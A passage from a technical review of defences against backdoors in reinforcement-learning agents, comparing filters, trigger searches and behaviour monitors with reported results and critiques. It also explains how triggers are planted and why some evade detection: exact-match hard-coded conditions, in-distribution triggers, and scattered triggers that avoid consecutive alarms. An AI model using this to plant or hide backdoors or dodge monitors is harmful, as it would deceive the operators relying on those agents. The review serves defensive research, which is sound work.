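The two parts of the trigger are at right angles, so the fraction of its length that remains after the projection is √(1 − η²). In the three-dimensional example, the trigger (0, 4, 3) has an η of 3/5 but still keeps 4/5 of its length. The third column below applies this formula to their figures.

| Attack | η | Length left after projection | Recovery, projection | Recovery, autoencoder |
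|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | about 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | about 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | about 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| 2019 attack | 36.0% | about 93% | 0.0% | 100% |

The projection worked only when the trigger lay almost entirely outside the safe subspace. Uddin and colleagues conclude that η is the sole predictor of recovery. The results fit that claim, but there are only four figures, and in another run of the same comparison the recovery for SleeperNets was 7.5% instead of 22.1%. A safer conclusion is that a defender can infer little from an attack's name. BadRL was the easiest attack to defend against in this comparison, but Cui and colleagues reported that the same kind of filter failed against it in Atari games.

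The projection can also be used to detect triggers, by measuring how much of each observation it removes. This worked well for triggers confined to E⊥, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. For the last three attacks in the table, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62, close to chance. In some cases, triggered observations looked *more* normal than clean ones, because the tampering reduced the part of the signal outside the subspace.

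The filter is more practical in the mobile network. Each observation has 160 numbers instead of 28,224, so the calculation takes almost no time, and an operator can collect clean data in a closed test cell before the agent goes live. The measurements are also strongly correlated, so a few directions describe most of their variation.

None of this gives the attacker a reason to keep the trigger out of the safe subspace. The tampering in these experiments lowers the data rate and raises the error rate, as poor reception does. Someone causing real interference near an antenna would presumably produce similar changes without trying. To keep a trigger inside E⊥, the attacker would have to know the safe subspace and adjust many of the 160 numbers to fit it. Each measurement also stays in the agent's window for 20 steps, so an attacker who alters the live data cannot choose a new pattern for the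 whole window at every step. A trigger restricted to E⊥ is therefore harder to produce than an unrestricted one, and it is also easier to remove.

The last column of the table suggests a better filter. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Uddin and colleagues trained one on clean measurements only and gave the agent its reconstructions instead of the original measurements. The projection is the simplest kind of autoencoder, limited to straight directions. A network without that limit can learn which values occur together, so it can correct a combination that never occurs, even if each value is normal on its own. Removing the missing-tile trigger requires this ability, but nobody has reported trying an autoencoder on it. Uddin and colleagues did not report how the autoencoder affects clean performance or test it against an adaptive attacker,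 who could look for a trigger that the autoencoder reproduces.

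## Defence by finding the trigger and retraining

Instead of filtering every observation while the agent is in use, the defender can look for the trigger once, before the agent goes live, and then retrain the agent to ignore it. The search may return a pattern too inaccurate to train against, and retraining may damage ordinary play even when the pattern is right.

### The smallest pattern that forces an action

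The best-known search is Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers. It takes the attacker's stamping formula, s' = (1 − m) * s + m * D, and treats the mask m and the pattern D as unknowns. On an agent, the search has four steps:

1. Choose an action a, such as "left", and collect a set of clean observations.
2. Adjust m and D to make this sum as small as possible: the average of loss(π(· | s'), a) over the observations, plus λ × (the sum of the values in m). The loss is large when the agent is unlikely to choose a on a stamped observation. The second term charges for every pixel the mask covers, and λ sets the price.
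3. Repeat for each of the other actions.
4. Compare the sizes of the masks.

A pattern that makes an agent without a backdoor choose "left" in every situation should have to cover much of the screen, because it must outweigh everything else the agent can see. A backdoor lets a small pattern force the attacker's action, so the mask for that action should be unusually small.

To decide which mask sizes are unusual, the defender takes the median size and measures how far each size is from it. Suppose the four Breakout masks cover 9, 300, 340 and 410 pixels. The median is 320, the distances are 311, 20, 20 and 90, and the median distance is 55. Each mask's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 × 55. The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. The 9-pixel mask has an index of 3.8 and the 410-pixel mask has an index of 1.1. Neural Cleanse treats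 an index above 2 as suspicious.

This test has very little data in Breakout, which has only four actions, whereas an image classifier may have hundreds of classes. An agent without a backdoor might also have a small mask for some action. For example, a few pixels that resemble a ball near the left edge could plausibly make the agent move the paddle left in many situations.

The corner patch suits this search well, because one small mask describes it in every frame and a targeted patch forces the same action whatever the state of the game. The search could in principle also find the missing brick that Vyas and colleagues used in 2024, which the projection filter cannot remove. The missing brick is a fixed block of background colour in a fixed place, so the stamping formula can express it. By contrast, no single mask describes the lava cross, because it can appear in many places on its grid.

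Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on their own Breakout agents in 2019. For the targeted agent, it returned a mark close enough to the real patch that a defender could have recognised it by eye. For the untargeted agent, it returned a different pattern for each of the four actions and missed the patch. An untargeted patch forces no single action, so there is no shortcut to one action for the search to find. They also describe a backdoor whose trigger works only when the agent would otherwise have chosen certain actions. Nobody had shown how to defend against it at the time. A search that averages over all observations would score such a trigger poorly. The search also cannot go through actions one by one in an agent with continuous outputs, such as joint forces.

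### Looking for the trigger's effects instead

Some methods for classifiers look for signs of a trigger without reconstructing it. One of these, activation clustering, examines the training data, so only a customer who ran the training can use it. The defender collects the observations that led to a given action, records the activity of the network's last layer for each, and sorts the results into two groups. If the network has a backdoor, one group should contain the triggered observations.

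This failed on the targeted Breakout agent, and Kiourti and colleagues blamed the small amount of poisoning. Only one training observation in 4,000 contained the patch, too few to form a group. But even when they raised the share of triggered observations in the sample to 10%, those observations still ended up inside one of two clean groups, because the agent seemed to choose the target action for two different reasons in ordinary play. Sorting into three groups separated them, but the experimenters could tell that three was the right number only because they knew which observations contained the patch.

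STRIP, also from 2019, checks observations while the agent is running. It blends each incoming observation with several stored clean ones and compares the agent's action probabilities across the blends. Blending two ordinary Breakout frames gives an unclear image, so the agent's choice should vary from one blend to the next. If the incoming observation contains a trigger patch that survives the blending, the agent keeps choosing the same action.

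STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when probabilities are spread out and low when they are concentrated. Entropy is 2 bits when four actions are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits when one action has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. A blend with low entropy is a warning sign. STRIP doesn't need to guess the trigger, but it still assumes that the trigger works in any state and leads to one action.

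STRIP, a simple test, does very well on the patch. Guo and Huang measured how well several detectors recognised triggered steps in three Atari games. STRIP had the highest average AUROC, 0.900, ahead of the detector their paper proposes. They adapted Neural Cleanse to flag steps where the network's activity resembled its response to the reconstructed trigger, and it scored 0.714. However, STRIP needs the agent's action probabilities, which a supplier might not provide.

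### What BIRD and SHINE take from rewards

BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) reconstruct the trigger in agents rather than classifiers, and they use the reward, which a classifier doesn't have. Yu and colleagues describe both as relying on reward anomalies.

BIRD needs the agent's value network, according to Guo and Huang. The original patch attack changes the rewards that follow the trigger, and the value network learns from those rewards, so an observation stamped with the trigger may receive an abnormal value. BIRD can therefore search for a trigger that produces abnormal values, without testing each action in turn. It then fine-tunes the agent (trains it further from its existing weights) while constraining the activity of the neurons that respond to the backdoor. An agent needs its value network only during training, so a supplier may have no reason to deliver it.

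SHINE starts from complete episodes. Its code builds on EDGE, a 2021 method for explaining an agent's results. EDGE learns to predict an episode's final reward from its individual steps, and so indicates which steps mattered most. A trigger is likely to appear in those steps, so SHINE uses them to reconstruct the pattern and then retrains the agent so that the pattern no longer affects it.

Papers disagree about what a defender needs to use SHINE. Guo and Huang list it among the defences that assume a clean environment. *Plan2Cleanse* describes it as a defence for poisoned environments that needs no clean data, and its attempt to reproduce SHINE used a trigger rate of 20 to 25%. If SHINE does need data in which the trigger appears, a customer who has only a downloaded agent and a clean simulator could not use it.

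### How well the repairs work on the patch

The table gives average returns from Yu and colleagues, who developed a rival defence. Every row except the first is with the patch present.

| Agent | Breakout | Space Invaders | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no patch | 445.3 | 722.2 | 16.9 |
| No defence | 33.1 | 114.1 | 2.1 |
| Further training without a search | 309.0 | 752.0 | 3.0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 23.2 | 396.7 | 0.1 |
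| STRIP | 444.6 | 796.2 | 15.6 |
| BIRD | 404.0 | 653.2 | not given |
| SHINE | 570.9 | 951.5 | 17.9 |

The third row is the most useful baseline because it shows what training achieves without a search for the trigger. In Space Invaders, this training removed the backdoor's effect completely, so BIRD's and SHINE's recoveries in that game are weak evidence that finding the trigger helped. In Breakout, it recovered about two thirds of the lost return. In Pong, it recovered almost nothing and also cut the clean score from 16.9 to 7.1. Knowing the trigger therefore seems to help in Breakout and Pong.

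In two of the three games, the agent did slightly worse with Neural Cleanse than with no defence, and the defence reduced the clean Breakout score to 252.5. Yu and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate reconstruction of the trigger. Evidently, a reconstructed trigger can look right to a person, as it did in 2019, and still not be good enough to repair the agent.

Neural Cleanse also did harm in the Atari tests in *Plan2Cleanse*. It reduced the Breakout agent's score from 22.93 to 8.22 without the patch, and from 16.25 to 6.45 with it. With BIRD, the agent scored 19.90 with the patch. The undefended scores with and without the patch are much closer than in other tests because games ended after 550 steps and the trigger rate was only 20%, so there was little damage to repair. BIRD's figures also need some caution because its averages and standard deviations are identical with and without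 the patch in both Breakout and Pong, which would be very unlikely if they came from separate runs.

The repairs also take time. In the same comparison by Yu and colleagues, BIRD needed 12 minutes to reconstruct the trigger and 1.13 hours to fine-tune the agent. SHINE needed 4.80 hours for reconstruction and 1.95 hours for fine-tuning, and played ten times as many episodes. Training a new Atari agent takes roughly 8 to 10 hours on 2017 hardware, and presumably less on the newer graphics card used in the comparison. A customer with 6.75 hours to spend on SHINE may therefore be able to train a replacement in a trusted simulator instead, which would remove the backdoor without searching for the trigger. Repair makes more sense for agents that take far longer to train than to fine-tune.

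### When the reward or the pattern changes

Attacks with bounded rewards plant the same kind of patch without abnormal rewards in the training data. Yu and colleagues tested BIRD and SHINE against one of these attacks, and against a patch that moves around the four corners of the screen over four steps. They also tested triggers made up of actions by several team members. The figures are mitigation rates.

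| Defence | Ordinary attacks | Bounded rewards | Moving patch | Team members' actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.883 | 0.641 | 0.737 | 0.817 |
| SHINE | 1.074 | 0.722 | 0.875 | 0.840 |

Both defences weakened most under bounded rewards, even though the other two triggers look far less like the original patch. This fits Yu and colleagues' explanation that the searches depend on reward anomalies. A defence can therefore be less effective against a familiar trigger because of how the attacker planted it.

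The first column averages eight tests for each defence, only three of them in Atari. BIRD has no result for Pong and SHINE has none for Seaquest. On the seven tests they share, BIRD averages 0.87 and SHINE 1.07, so the missing games make little difference to the ranking. The mixture of environments matters more. The Atari averages, 0.92 for BIRD and 1.25 for SHINE, are fairer starting points for measuring a fall on the moving patch, since that test also used single agents. SHINE then falls from 1.25 to 0.875, rather than from 1.074.

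But SHINE's starting point is also inflated, because it scored well above the clean agent in Breakout and Space Invaders. With every rate capped at 1, its average over the eight ordinary tests is 0.96. The drop from 0.96 to 0.722 under bounded rewards is still a real loss, but smaller than it appears in the table.

The tables in Yu and colleagues' paper also contradict its criticism that SHINE struggles with the triggers in two-player contests. The win rates they report for SHINE in the three contests give mitigation rates of 0.95, 1.16 and 0.85, an average of 0.99.

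Bounded rewards weakened these defences, but editing the network's weights after training defeated both in the 2025 tests by Vyas and colleagues. BIRD may have failed because the value network never learned from altered rewards if training was not tampered with, so its estimates would contain no trace of the trigger. This explains SHINE's failure less well, because a triggered agent still loses its games and SHINE can start from those games. Another possible explanation is that the edited weights are hard to change by further training.

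### A backdoor outside the network

In all the attacks so far, the backdoor is in the network itself. Guo and Huang also tested an attack they call *hard-coded*, in which the backdoor is outside the network. A conditional statement switches the agent from a normal policy to a second, badly behaved one when the trigger appears. The table gives their average AUROC values for the corner patch in three Atari games.

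| Detector | Backdoor learned in training | Hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 |

B3D, a version of Neural Cleanse that needs only the agent's outputs, replaced the original for the hard-coded agents. It scored exactly 0.500 in every game, the score a detector would get if its search had found nothing.

A learned backdoor usually responds a little to patterns that are nearly right, and a search can use these responses to get closer to the trigger. A backdoor written as a conditional statement can require an exact match, so eight correct pixels out of nine have no more effect than none. Nine pixels with 256 possible values each allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ patterns, far too many to try one by one. An exact condition would also explain STRIP's failure, because blending changes the patch's pixel values and they would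 no longer match. SHINE analyses each step using the complete episode around it, after the bad behaviour has happened, so it does not have to activate the backdoor itself.

SHINE's score of 0.826 is for recognising triggered steps and doesn't measure repair. Retraining the honest policy's network would leave the attack's conditional statement and second policy in place. The attack threatens customers who must run a sealed program or send their observations to a supplier's server. Someone who receives only a file of weights and runs it in their own program isn't exposed to it, and someone who can read the supplier's code has a good chance of spotting it.

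### Searching for an opponent's trigger

When the trigger is an opponent's behaviour rather than a pattern of pixels, the defender has to search sequences of movements of unknown length, and each movement may consist of many continuous quantities. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by training an opponent to find the trigger.

The suspect agent stays fixed and plays against a new opponent that earns whatever the suspect loses. Each round has two phases. In the first, the opponent acts for N steps and receives the suspect's reward with the sign reversed. In the second, it stops acting for 50 steps while the defender watches what happens to the suspect. With r_t for the suspect's reward at step t, the opponent learns to maximise

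−(r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(N−1) r_{N−1}) + γ^N × verdict,

where the verdict is positive if the suspect fails during the second phase and negative otherwise. In contests between humanoid robots, failure means falling over. For the four-legged robots, it means an abnormally low total reward.

The waiting phase is needed because a triggered agent does not fail at once. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, its accumulated reward became clearly lower than an honest agent's only after about 40 steps. Whether the backdoor activates also depends on how a game begins, so they repeat the whole procedure from many random starting conditions and count how often it finds a trigger. The sequences it finds, which they call pseudo triggers, only approximate the planted one.

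The repair continues the agent's training on a mixture of ordinary games and games with the pseudo triggers. The repaired agents' win rates were at least 3% better than with the earlier remedy from *BACKDOORL*, which used only ordinary games. The search needs only the agent's behaviour and the environment's rewards, but the repair requires changing the agent's weights.

Training an opponent on reversed rewards is close to the method *Adversarial Policies* used to find opponents that defeat honest agents, so a strange sequence that makes an agent fall does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Guo and colleagues report that their method told all backdoored and honest agents apart, which suggests that such false alarms were not a problem at the amount of training they used. A longer search might still uncover weaknesses that nobody planted.

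### Tree search instead of a trained opponent

*Plan2Cleanse* (May 2026) searches for the sequences directly, using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play board games. Each node of the tree is a situation in the game and each branch is something the opponent could do next. The search works as follows:

1. Start from a situation in the simulator and follow the tree to a situation that needs a new branch.
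2. Choose a new opponent action. With a set probability, pick it at random from all possible actions. Otherwise, pick it from the region of actions that lie closer to the best one so far than to any other action already tried.
3. Let the suspect agent respond, simulate the following steps, and add up its rewards with the sign reversed.
4. Pass the result back up the tree. The value of an action is the reversed reward it brings at once plus γ times the value of the best action that can follow it.
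5. When the budget runs out, replay the highest-scoring sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

This gradually concentrates the search on actions that have already hurt the agent. The table compares it with PolicyCleanse and with trying random actions. Each figure is the share of 500 searches that found at least one valid trigger within 1,000 episodes. The last three rows come from a simulated mobile network, where a malicious phone sends a sequence of signal measurements to a backdoored controller. These three rows differ in how readily the controller responds to its trigger.

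| Suspect agent | Random actions | PolicyCleanse | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network controller, responds readily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network controller, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network controller, responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The tree search has its clearest advantage when attempts to trigger the backdoor rarely succeed, because it can build on a single success, while a trained opponent needs frequent successes to learn from. For the four-legged robot, PolicyCleanse did no better than random actions. Random actions often trigger the backdoor there, probably because that robot has fewer ways to move.

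These figures for PolicyCleanse come from a rival paper, but they are plausible. The original paper reported 80% for the humanoid with 3,000 episodes, and *Plan2Cleanse* reports that its 60.9% figure matches that paper's curve at 1,000 episodes. The tree search also needed fewer simulated steps per trigger, on average 46 compared with 765 for the humanoid and 384 compared with 1,296 for the four-legged robot. It found no valid trigger in agents without a backdoor.

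Its repair leaves the agent's neural network unchanged. While the agent is running, a monitor checks whether the opponent's latest action falls in a region that the search marked as dangerous. If it does, the program simulates several hundred short continuations, each starting with a slightly altered version of the agent's action, and takes the action that led to the best result. For the robots, this takes about 2,000 simulated steps for every action replaced. For the network controller, it takes about 50 steps and an average of 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most control loops in such networks, but not for the fastest, which run every 10 milliseconds.

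The humanoid won 34.7% of triggered games without a defence, 39.7% after PolicyCleanse's retraining and 53.3% with replanning. An honest agent won 47.0%. A defence that only removed the backdoor should not beat the honest agent, so some of the gain from replanning probably comes from giving the agent a simulator to plan with. An honest agent with the same planner would have been the right comparison. Retraining did better for the four-legged robot, which won 40.3% compared with 31.3% with replanning. Replanning also depends on the earlier search, because the monitor does nothing when the real trigger lies outside the marked regions.

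For patches on the screen, *Plan2Cleanse* uses a much simpler search. It divides the picture into 49 cells of 12 by 12 pixels and paints over one cell at a time. A frame counts only if exactly one cell changes the agent's choice, and the cell that does so in the most frames is the suspected location. In 1,000 frames from an agent with a 4 by 4 square as its trigger, 15 frames counted, and 14 of them identified the correct cell. In an agent without a backdoor, shown the same kind of trigger, 18 frames counted, and the most frequent cell accounted for 9 of them.

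The share of votes differs clearly between the two agents (93% and 50%), but the underlying numbers are close, at 14 and 9 in 1,000 frames. The method also cannot find a patch that the defender has never seen in use, because painting over a cell reveals something only if the trigger is already there. The defended Pong agent's average result, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.993 with a 3 by 3 patch to 0.753 with a 5 by 5 patch, although both fit inside a single cell.

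### What a failed search proves

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a backdoor by an amount that depends on how often it would have found one. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the search and d the chance that the search finds it if it exists. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after a failed search is

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose a customer thinks one agent in ten from a certain supplier has a backdoor, so p is 0.1. The detection rates above then give very different assurances:

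| Search and kind of backdoor | d | Probability of a backdoor after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, humanoid | 0.997 | 0.03% |
| Tree search, controller that responds rarely | 0.735 | 2.9% |
| PolicyCleanse, controller that responds rarely | 0.121 | 8.9% |
| Any search that cannot express the trigger | 0 | 10% |

The customer does not know which row applies, because that depends on the attacker's choice of trigger. The value of d comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, and an attacker who knows how the search works can choose a backdoor it cannot find. Neural Cleanse tries patterns in a fixed place that force one action, so its failure to find a trigger in an agent is almost no evidence against an untargeted backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse* scores candidate triggers by how much reward the agent loses soon afterwards. A backdoor that quietly leaks information, or does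 its damage long after the trigger, might never score high enough for the search to explore it.

*Plan2Cleanse* acknowledges that its search may miss rare triggers and suggests repeating it from different random starting points. At PolicyCleanse's average success rate of 12.1% per search, 20 independent repeats would find a trigger about 92% of the time. But that average has a standard deviation of 13.3 points, so the search may find some agents' triggers fairly often and others' almost never. Even 20 repeats would help little with the second group. Where d is zero, as with an exact nine-pixel condition that the search has no realistic chance of hitting, repeating the search indefinitely would still leave the customer with the original one in ten.

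## Defence by watching the agent's activations and actions

A defender who cannot find a trigger in advance can still watch for its effects. An attacker can choose from a practically unlimited number of triggers, but a harmful backdoor must make the agent act differently from an agent without the backdoor in the same situation. Yu and colleagues designed BehaviorGuard around this argument and call their defence "trigger-agnostic". In 2024, Vyas and colleagues had made a similar argument about the network's neurons, whose activity they expected to change when a trigger appears, however well the trigger blends into the scene.

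A detector that doesn't take the observation as input cannot depend directly on the trigger's colour, size or position. It also doesn't need abnormal rewards in the training data, so it avoids one weakness of BIRD and SHINE.

The defender can't check what an agent without the backdoor would have done, since anyone who had such an agent would use it instead. The detectors therefore compare the agent with typical behaviour in clean play, and they can miss an action that is typical in general but wrong at that moment. In Breakout, for example, "left" is a common action, but a backdoor might make the agent choose it while the ball is dropping on the right.

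| Detector | What it measures | Clean play used | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues, 2024 | Activity of the network's neurons | 10,000 episodes | None built in |
| BehaviorGuard, 2026 | Action probabilities | 1,000 episodes | Replaces some actions |
| PolicyGuard, 2026 | Observations together with actions | 20,000 episodes | None built in |

### Neuron activity in LavaWorld

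Vyas and colleagues trained an honest agent and a backdoored agent in Parameterized LavaWorld, the grid from Ashcraft and Karra, with the lava cross as the trigger. After 60 million frames, both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the cross.

They first compared the activity of 256 neurons when the cross was in view and when the goal was in view, and found statistically significant differences. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an untampered network would also respond differently to a green square and a pattern of lava. At the 5% significance level they used, about 13 of the 256 neurons would pass the test by chance. The samples also included several steps from the same episode, which are not independent.

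Their detector is simple and learns only from clean play:

1. Record the neurons' activity in episodes without the trigger.
2. Set a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, for example the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2% of its activity.
3. While the agent is running, count the neurons outside their limits.
4. Flag the episode if the count exceeds a threshold.

Each neuron's limits exclude the lowest and highest 2% of its values in clean play, so it is outside them 4% of the time. In a network of 256 neurons, about ten would be outside their limits at any moment, and the threshold has to allow for them. The paper is unclear about how many neurons the detector counts. It describes limits for 64 neurons but reports thresholds of up to 80, which a count of 64 neurons could never exceed.

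Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of limits with 80 thresholds each, or 720 settings. The best one caught 92% of the episodes with the cross and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones. They needed triggered episodes to find this setting, and a defender has none. A defender could use clean play to choose a threshold with 3% false alarms, but would not know how many triggered episodes it would catch. The choice of limits probably matters little, since most of the nine pairs had an AUROC above 0.95. The highest was 0.98 in the paper's results section but 0.96 in its introduction.

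The experiment lacks an important control. Vyas and colleagues had an agent without a backdoor but do not report how the detector responds when that agent sees the cross. The cross almost never occurs in clean play, so that agent's neurons might also leave their usual range. If so, the detector would be responding to unfamiliar images rather than to a backdoor. It would still catch the cross, but it would also flag rare, harmless images and might miss a trigger that looks more ordinary.

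In their 2025 paper on supply-chain attacks, Vyas and colleagues still recommend analysing neuron activity as more promising than inspecting observations, but they did not test their own detector against InfrectroRL, their weight-editing attack. It is hard to predict whether the detector would catch it. The detector counts neurons outside their limits, and that count is already around ten. The attack uses only one neuron per layer, so adding one or two to the count would barely change it. But those neurons are inactive in clean play, so a detector that measured how far each neuron strays, instead of counting how many do, might find the attack easily.

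### BehaviorGuard's drift score

BehaviorGuard condenses its comparison with clean play into a single drift score at each step. For K possible actions, the score at step t is

```
drift_t = ½ × [ ((p_1 − μ_1) / σ_1)² + … + ((p_K − μ_K) / σ_K)² ]
```

Here p_k is the current probability of action k, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean play. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to each σ to avoid division by zero.

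Suppose an agent has two actions, each with a mean probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities are (0.6, 0.4), each is one standard deviation from its mean, and the score is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. If they are (0.9, 0.1), each is four standard deviations away, and the score is ½ × (16 + 16) = 16. Because the deviations are squared, one strong preference raises the score much more than several mild ones.

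The means and standard deviations are computed over all of clean play, regardless of what is on the screen, so the score can miss an action that is wrong only for the current screen. For example, an agent might choose left with certainty half of the time and right with certainty the other half. Each action then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every clean step scores 1. If a trigger makes the agent choose left with certainty at the wrong moment, that step also scores 1. The method therefore suits agents that usually spread their probabilities over several actions but put unusually high probability on one action when triggered.

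BehaviorGuard judges a whole stretch of play by combining the average drift score with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean play. It raises an alarm if the combined value is higher than in 95% of clean runs, so it also flags about one clean run in twenty. Yu and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.90 in each of their Atari games.

In two-player contests, the backdoor had the opposite effect on the scores. In the example Yu and colleagues show, an honest agent's scores varied widely because its opponent's behaviour did, while the backdoored agent's scores were unusually concentrated. They therefore added a measure of how abruptly the rarity of the scores changes from step to step. Without it, the AUROC in three contests fell from 0.96–0.98 to 0.80–0.84, and the share of triggers caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from about 90% to about 50%. No single measure of how backdoors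 change an agent's behaviour worked equally well everywhere, though backdoors may always change it in some way.

### Replacing the agent's actions

BehaviorGuard also tries to repair the agent's behaviour while it is running. It first builds a list of the most common action at each step of clean games. Then, whenever the last five drift scores are all above the score's 95th percentile, it replaces the agent's next action with the listed one with a probability of 0.5. In tests, probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5 gave a clear improvement, and higher ones added little.

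The results are very good. The table gives the mitigation rates that Yu and colleagues report for their own method.

| Attack | Mitigation rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks, nine tasks | 1.054 |
| Bounded rewards | 1.090 |
| Patch moving around the four corners, single agent | 0.981 |
| Team members' actions, cooperative tasks | 0.953 |

With every rate capped at 1, the average for ordinary attacks is 0.99, so the high figure doesn't come from a few games offsetting failures in others. The apparent improvement under bounded rewards is probably due to the choice of tasks, since the average for ordinary attacks in the four Atari games alone is also 1.090. The defence seems to work equally well whether or not the training rewards looked abnormal, as expected, since it never uses them. The moving patch reduced the rate by 0.11 from the same Atari average.

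When no trigger was present, the agent with BehaviorGuard scored slightly higher than the undefended agent in all four Atari games. Calibration took 19 minutes, and running 1,000 games took 16 minutes with the defence and 14 without it, so the method is much faster than retraining.

It is less clear why the repair works so well. The listed action depends only on the number of steps played. At step 300, BehaviorGuard inserts whatever the agent most often did at step 300 in other games, even if the ball is in a different place. The agent still chooses about half of the actions while the trigger is active. Yet in Pong, the defended agent averaged 20.0 out of 21 under the untargeted attack, higher than the 16.9 the undefended agent averaged without any trigger.

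A possible explanation is that the games were too similar. The Atari emulator is deterministic unless researchers add randomness, so a fixed list of good moves can score well in games that start in the same way. The scores varied from game to game, so this can't be the whole explanation. Playing the list on its own, without the agent, would show how much of the recovery comes from the list. If the list scores well, the repair may fail in any setting where events vary more from run to run, such as a robot working in a room where objects get moved.

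### PolicyGuard and unfamiliar combinations

BehaviorGuard ignores the agent's situation, whereas PolicyGuard, from Guo and Huang, evaluates each observation together with the agent's action. For example, it can treat choosing left as normal when the ball is on the left but suspicious when the ball is on the right.

The method uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction. The variance is small for inputs similar to the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. Guo and Huang train the model on 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps to predict an episode's final reward from its steps. They then ignore the predicted reward and use the variance as a suspicion score.

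A neural network first turns each step into a point in an abstract space, so that similar steps lie close together. The similarity of two points a distance d apart is

k = exp(−d² / 2),

where d is in units of the model's length scale. If the model had only one reference point, with a known value, the variance at another point would be 1 − k²:

| Distance from the reference point | Similarity k | Variance |
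|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The real model has many reference points, which it learns from clean play, and it is uncertain about their values.

The network is recurrent, and the model needs a complete episode, but a detector has to judge a step before the episode ends. Guo and Huang solve this with *pseudo trajectories*. At step 50, for example, PolicyGuard joins the 50 steps played so far to steps 51 to 200 of a stored clean episode. It does this with many stored episodes, calculates the variance at step 50 for each, discards the highest and lowest quarters of these variances, and averages the rest. Detection was best with more than 64 stored episodes.

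PolicyGuard had an average AUROC of 0.856 against corner patches in three Atari games and 0.859 against opponents' actions in four two-player contests. Its lowest score was 0.766, in the race between four-legged robots. The corresponding averages were 0.868 and 0.878 against Guo and Huang's hard-coded backdoors, which lie outside the network. PolicyGuard uses only what the agent observes and does, so the backdoor's location makes little difference.

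PolicyGuard also detected the inception attack, whose rewards all look normal, with an AUROC of 0.843 in Pong and 0.864 in Breakout, close to its results for the ordinary patch attack. This shows that the detector does not depend on abnormal rewards. The results provide little evidence about other triggers, because the trigger was still a small square.

### What the theorem and the test steps leave open

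Guo and Huang support the method with a theorem that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than clean ones. But the theorem assumes, among other things, that triggered steps lie further from the reference points than clean steps do. Whether this is true is most of what a defender would want to know, and it depends on the attacker's trigger and on the network that places the points.

The proof also seems to have a gap, because it assumes that a point further from every reference point must have a higher variance. Suppose two reference points have known values and a similarity of 0.9 to each other. A clean step with a similarity of 0.85 to each has a variance of 0.24. A triggered step with similarities of 0.80 and 0.55 is further from both, but its variance is only 0.21. The variance depends on how the points are arranged as well as on their distances. The case for PolicyGuard therefore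 rests on the experiments.

In those experiments, the trigger had a 20% chance of starting on each step, so it would start at step 5 on average, and by step 10 in 89% of games. Guo and Huang scored only the first four steps after activation, so nearly all the triggered steps in the test should come from the opening of a game. Because openings tend to be similar, clean data cover them well and a strange step should stand out. A trigger in the middle of a long game could be harder to detect. Guo and Huang don't say whether the clean steps used for comparison came from the same part of the game.

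### Which triggers the tests covered

Only the 2024 detector was tested on a trigger made of ordinary parts of the scene, the lava cross. Its success there is the best direct evidence that watching an agent's reactions can work where a filter for foreign objects may fail. But the test covered only one trigger in one small grid, so the broader claim that neuron activity reveals triggers however well they are hidden is an inference from that case.

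BehaviorGuard's tests covered a wider range of attacks, including some triggered by the actions of opponents or teammates. But the triggers for single agents were all foreign patches, including the sequential one, which moves around the corners. This narrow choice of triggers matters less than it would for a filter, because BehaviorGuard never takes the picture as input. If a missing brick made the agent behave exactly as the patch does, the drift scores would be the same.

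The range of behaviours is the bigger gap. Yu and colleagues report that their defence, BehaviorGuard, is more reliable against sustained misbehaviour than against isolated deviations. This is because it replaces actions only after five alarms in a row. BadRL does great damage in Breakout with a trigger that rarely appears. If the triggered steps are scattered through the game, five alarms in a row may never occur, in which case BehaviorGuard would not replace any actions. Yu and colleagues mention BadRL but do not report a test against it.

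None of the triggers used to test PolicyGuard, which are shown in its appendix, is in-distribution. The Atari triggers are corner patches, and the opponents' triggers are random movements. PolicyGuard could detect a corner patch from the unusual image, the unusual action, or both, and the AUROC doesn't show how much each contributes. An in-distribution trigger would make the image less unusual. The experimenters could measure the image's contribution by showing the patch to an agent without a backdoor. If the variance rose as much as it does for the backdoored agent, the detector would be responding mainly to the patch.

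The two-player results help a little, because those triggers add no foreign pixels. But an opponent moving at random is also unusual for an agent trained against competent opponents. The standing opponent in *BACKDOORL*, or a rare but sensible manoeuvre, would be a harder test. Neither BehaviorGuard nor PolicyGuard reports results for the lava cross or the missing brick, although the code for both triggers is public or was due to be released.

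### The quality of the clean baseline

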